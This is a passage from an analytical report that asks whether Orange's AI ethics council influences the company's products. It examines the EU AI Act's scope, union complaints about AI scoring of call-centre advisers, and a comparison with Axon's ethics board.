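These rules do not clearly cover either of Orange's later products. The Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes from its list of high-risk biometric systems those whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Live Recognition would probably qualify for that exception when a bank uses it to check an identity card.

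The JUMO loans may be outside the Act. Its scope clause, which Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces with the 2026 amendments, covers systems run from outside the EU if people use their output inside it, but a decision on a loan in Burkina Faso takes effect there. The Act could still apply if an Orange company established in the EU used the system.

The loans are a good subject for the council even though African financial regulators have their own rules, because Orange set up the council to look beyond legal obligations. Under the 2021 procedure, an Orange employee or a customer representative could refer the loans to it.

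## AI analysis of customer calls in 2026 and the council's influence

In 2026 several unions accused Orange of using AI to monitor its telephone advisers. The council had studied AI in customer relations three years earlier, so if its advice shapes Orange's products, Orange's AI analysis of calls should show some sign of it.

### The plan and the tool

Orange presented its strategic plan, Trust the Future, on 19 February 2026, with "customer intimacy" as one of its three ambitions. Steve Jarrett, who was leading the company's AI work, gave AI a central role in the plan, according to TelecomTV's *How Orange is putting AI at the heart of its new strategy* (2026). FOCom, the communications federation of the union Force Ouvrière, reports a target of AI "augmenting" 100% of customer interactions. That target would be easy to meet if an automatic summary after each call counts, and it doesn't limit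 what else the AI does with the call.

Orange was already bringing AI into its French call centres. In early December 2025 it launched Mon Assistant IA (MAIA, "My AI Assistant") with the software company Verint. The assistant transcribes calls live, detects what the customer needs and shows the adviser relevant information. After the call it writes a summary for the customer's file. Nearly a third of call time used to be silence while advisers searched or typed, according to Orange Business' *47 million calls a year and a customer service team always striving*. About 20 advisers tried the assistant first, another 120 adopted it in October 2025, and Orange rolled it out to 3,000 in February 2026.

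The unions object mainly to a related function, Speech Analytics. According to the complaint by the union delegate Patrice Seurin, it records up to half of the calls, scores them automatically, flags departures from expected behaviour and produces reports for managers. Seurin treats Speech Analytics and MAIA as one tool. CGT FAPT, the CGT union's postal and telecom federation, distinguishes them in its leaflet *Speech Analytics* (2025), which gives prices of €0.13 per call for MAIA and €30 a month per adviser for Speech Analytics.

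A live assistant has to process every call it helps with, but it doesn't have to keep a recording or score the adviser. If Orange pays for the two functions separately, it could probably drop the scoring and keep the live assistance. Orange reported nearly a million assisted conversations a month, or about 330 per adviser. If it records half of them, it collects more than 160 recordings of each adviser every month. A manager with a team of ten could not listen to all of those and would need far fewer to coach someone.

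### What the unions said

In September 2025, the union CGT FAPT alleged that Orange had cancelled a pilot and gone straight to a national rollout, in breach of a 2011 agreement on experiments. Orange Business' account of 20 and then 120 advisers suggests a more gradual start, at least for MAIA. It doesn't show whether Orange negotiated locally first, as the union says the agreement required. CGT FAPT also wrote that an internal prevention group had recognised strong risks of mental overload, stress and permanent surveillance. Advisers were to get 15 minutes of online training and a 30-minute workshop.

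In October 2025 Orange's central works council gave an unfavourable opinion on the AI analysis of customer calls, but the company went ahead with it. The works council is made up of elected staff representatives, and Orange has to consult it on such projects.

In a complaint dated 10 March 2026, Seurin asked the labour inspectorate to make Orange suspend the tool until it complied with labour and data protection law. He argued that recording half of all calls went far beyond sampling, and that advisers had no clear way to contest a score that might affect their variable pay or career. He also invoked the AI Act's high-risk rules, which he expected to apply from August 2026 but which the EU has since postponed. The postponement does not affect his arguments from labour law and existing data protection law.

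It is unclear whether Seurin sent the complaint. The published copy is labelled a draft in its file name, and a week later the union CFE-CGC was still preparing to go to the inspectorate, according to En-Contact's *Orange France allegedly illegally listening to one million phone conversations per month* (2026). The magazine also reported CFE-CGC's claim that Orange had deployed the tool without consulting the unions. That claim is hard to reconcile with Seurin's file, which includes the works council's opinion and mentions several meetings with unions. The better-supported grievance is that Orange consulted staff representatives but told them too little and went ahead against their advice.

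CGT FAPT's *APC / Speech Analytics* (2026) reports a union poll that about 35% of staff on two customer service lines seem to have answered. Of those who replied, 55% did not know who had access to the recordings and 64% felt strong pressure. Their average stress level was 7.8 out of 10, but the union gave no earlier figure for comparison. Unhappy staff were probably more likely to reply to a union that opposed the tool. Still, not knowing who can hear a recording is a lack of information rather than a feeling, and Orange could fix it with a clear notice.

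FOCom then complained on 17 July 2026, in Remond's *Utilisation de l'IA chez Orange* (2026). The union alleges that Orange listens constantly to advisers' calls and records and analyses half of them. It says the company did not explain clearly when it records calls, how it chooses them, how the AI analyses them or how some conversations stay confidential. "Constantly" may be accurate if it refers to software that transcribes every call, but the union gives no evidence that managers listen all the time. FOCom appears to have taken the matter to the CNIL, though a missing verb in its text leaves this unclear.

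FOCom also objects that Orange asks staff to correct the AI tools that may later replace them. It would accept AI as an aid to decisions, but CGT FAPT wants Orange to withdraw Speech Analytics immediately.

### CFE-CGC's criteria and the works council

Orange's works council was also due to give an opinion on the group's whole AI strategy. Before the consultation, CFE-CGC Orange published the criteria it would use, in *Intelligence artificielle chez Orange* (2026). It approved of the announced topics, which included governance, ethics and transparency, but said it would judge Orange's answers rather than its intentions.

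CFE-CGC's first criterion is that managers, experts, staff representatives and the teams concerned should take part before choices become irreversible. For AI used in recruitment, evaluation or the organisation of work, it wants effective human supervision, decisions that staff can understand and trace, and a way to appeal. These demands apply to automated call scores. The union also plans to look at lost skills, workload, energy and water use, and dependence on foreign technology. It asks how Orange will use the time AI saves, for example to give advisers longer with each customer or to train them.

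Neither Orange nor the union appears to have published the outcome of the consultation. CFE-CGC did not include the ethics council among the people it wanted Orange to involve, even though ethics was on the agenda.

### Orange's side

Orange appears to have made no direct public reply to FOCom. Its position on the tool is known partly from its own publicity and partly from the unions, which have no reason to present it favourably. Seurin wrote that management denied any ordinary use of the tool for discipline. The word "ordinary" worried Seurin because French courts sometimes accept evidence that an employer obtained improperly, so a recording might still be used in a disciplinary case. According to CGT FAPT, management also promised no sanctions and no effect on variable pay.

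Orange gave a more general answer after a strike in May, rejecting the claim that its technologies were meant to intensify surveillance, according to Corvin (2026), in *Orange's AI rollout sparks strike and surveillance fears among French workers*. That dispute was mainly about software that locates field technicians and plans their work. CGT FAPT also complained that management had not handed over a privacy impact assessment. Management replied that the consultation covered ways of working, not the tool itself.

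Orange makes a reasonable case for the assistant. It reports higher customer satisfaction, shorter calls and fewer repeat calls, and having the right information on screen may well make an adviser's day easier. Orange Business puts the drop in repeat calls at more than 10% and the adoption rate at 95%. The adoption rate is weak evidence that advisers like the assistant, since CGT FAPT says they can't switch it off. None of these results obviously depends on scoring half the calls, and Orange did not mention recording when it announced MAIA.

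### No sign of the council

Orange called MAIA part of its "responsible, ethical AI" but did not say that the council had reviewed it. Orange Business did not mention an ethics review in its account of the rollout. Seurin, FOCom and CGT FAPT did not cite the council, its 2023 recommendations or the charter in their complaints.

This silence has several possible explanations. The council may have studied the tool and persuaded Orange to rule out sanctions, though lawyers or union pressure could equally have led to that promise. Orange may have relied on the 2023 recommendations without asking for a new opinion. Perhaps nobody referred the tool to the council, or the council objected unsuccessfully. Orange does not publish the council's opinions, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

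The silence is still weak evidence that the council has not recently given a favourable opinion. Orange has described the council's validation of its computer vision software as a selling point, and it could have cited a favourable opinion here to answer the unions and to sell similar software. Orange Business already offers other companies real-time transcription, recommendations and sentiment analysis for their advisers, according to Orange's *Ushering in a new era of trusted voice communication powered by AI*.

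The unions' silence is easier to explain, because they can't cite an opinion they haven't seen and they have stronger tools. Like the ethics council's opinion, the works council's isn't binding on Orange, but staff know that it was unfavourable and that management went ahead. The works council can also go to court, and has reportedly done so over the technicians' software.

The charter would not have helped the unions much, because it promises transparency only to customers and FOCom's main complaint is about what Orange told employees. Orange says it develops all new AI solutions according to the charter. If that includes this tool, a tool can apparently meet the charter even when half the polled advisers do not understand how much of their work Orange records.

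The ethics council could still ask whether Orange can offer the live help without the scores, whether a small random sample would be enough for coaching, and whether customers understand what happens to their side of the conversation, a subject the unions barely raise. If an employee referred the tool to the council, the unions would at least learn whether the 2021 procedure still works.

### Four signs of influence

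One product cannot settle how much the council matters in general. Four kinds of evidence would help more.

| Sign | What it would show | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| A product that Orange changed or stopped on the council's advice | The advice altered a decision | No example |
| A refusal by management, with reasons | The Executive Committee had to engage with the advice | No example |
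| A disagreement in public | Members can object where customers and staff can hear them | No example |
| An outside audit | Someone other than Orange has checked the council's work | No known audit |

The most important sign of the council's influence would be a case where a team removed a feature or collected less data after a review. Orange could easily provide such a case if one exists, and even one would be better evidence than another description of the procedure.

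A refusal with reasons may be a sign of influence, because a management that has to explain why it rejected advice has at least considered it. An adviser who is never refused may be avoiding difficult subjects. The lack of public disagreement is also ambiguous, because members who get their way in private have no reason to complain publicly.

Neither Donegan's 2021 comments nor the Ranking Digital Rights scorecards examined the council's cases. An investigation by the CNIL or the labour inspectorate could establish whether the call analysis is lawful, but it might not reveal what the council had advised.

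Accounts by council members would also be valuable, even without details of particular products. Members could say how often the council meets, whether it sees projects early enough to change them, and whether the Executive Committee replies. The fullest known description so far comes from an Orange employee, Adle-Aiguier.

There is better evidence that the council has influenced Orange's internal rules, given the charter and the studies that ethics officers receive. But this evidence falls well short of showing that the council is the "guarantor of responsible AI at Orange", as an Orange headline calls it.

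### A board that disagreed in public

The record is more visible at Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2019 its AI ethics board published a report advising against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed not to sell it, so anyone could compare the advice with the decision.

Three years later the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned and explained why in public, and Axon paused the project.

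The resignations show the strength of Axon's board but also its limits, since the company made its announcement despite the vote. Orange's council may have avoided a similar crisis because Orange listens to it, or because it has never faced such an extreme proposal. Outsiders might never find out if Orange ignored its council over the call analysis tool, whereas they learned within days that Axon had ignored its board.

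In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out five choices for a company: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions are binding, and its resources. Orange has disclosed most about the council's responsibilities and members. It has said little about how the council reaches decisions and almost nothing about its resources, such as staff time and access to technical documents. To give useful advice on a tool like Speech Analytics, members would need to see the scoring criteria and the managers' reports.

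### The council and Orange's lobbying

No available source connects the council with Orange's positions on the AI Act. On its page about public advocacy, Orange lists AI regulation among the subjects it raises with institutions and says that it meets the European Commission, Parliament and Council directly, but it does not mention the ethics council. Its example of work on AI is the 2020 inclusive AI charter with Arborus, which it dates to 2025. Adle-Aiguier did connect the council with the AI Act, but only as a way to prepare Orange's entities to comply with the law. Orange has never publicly asked the council to advise it on what to request from legislators.
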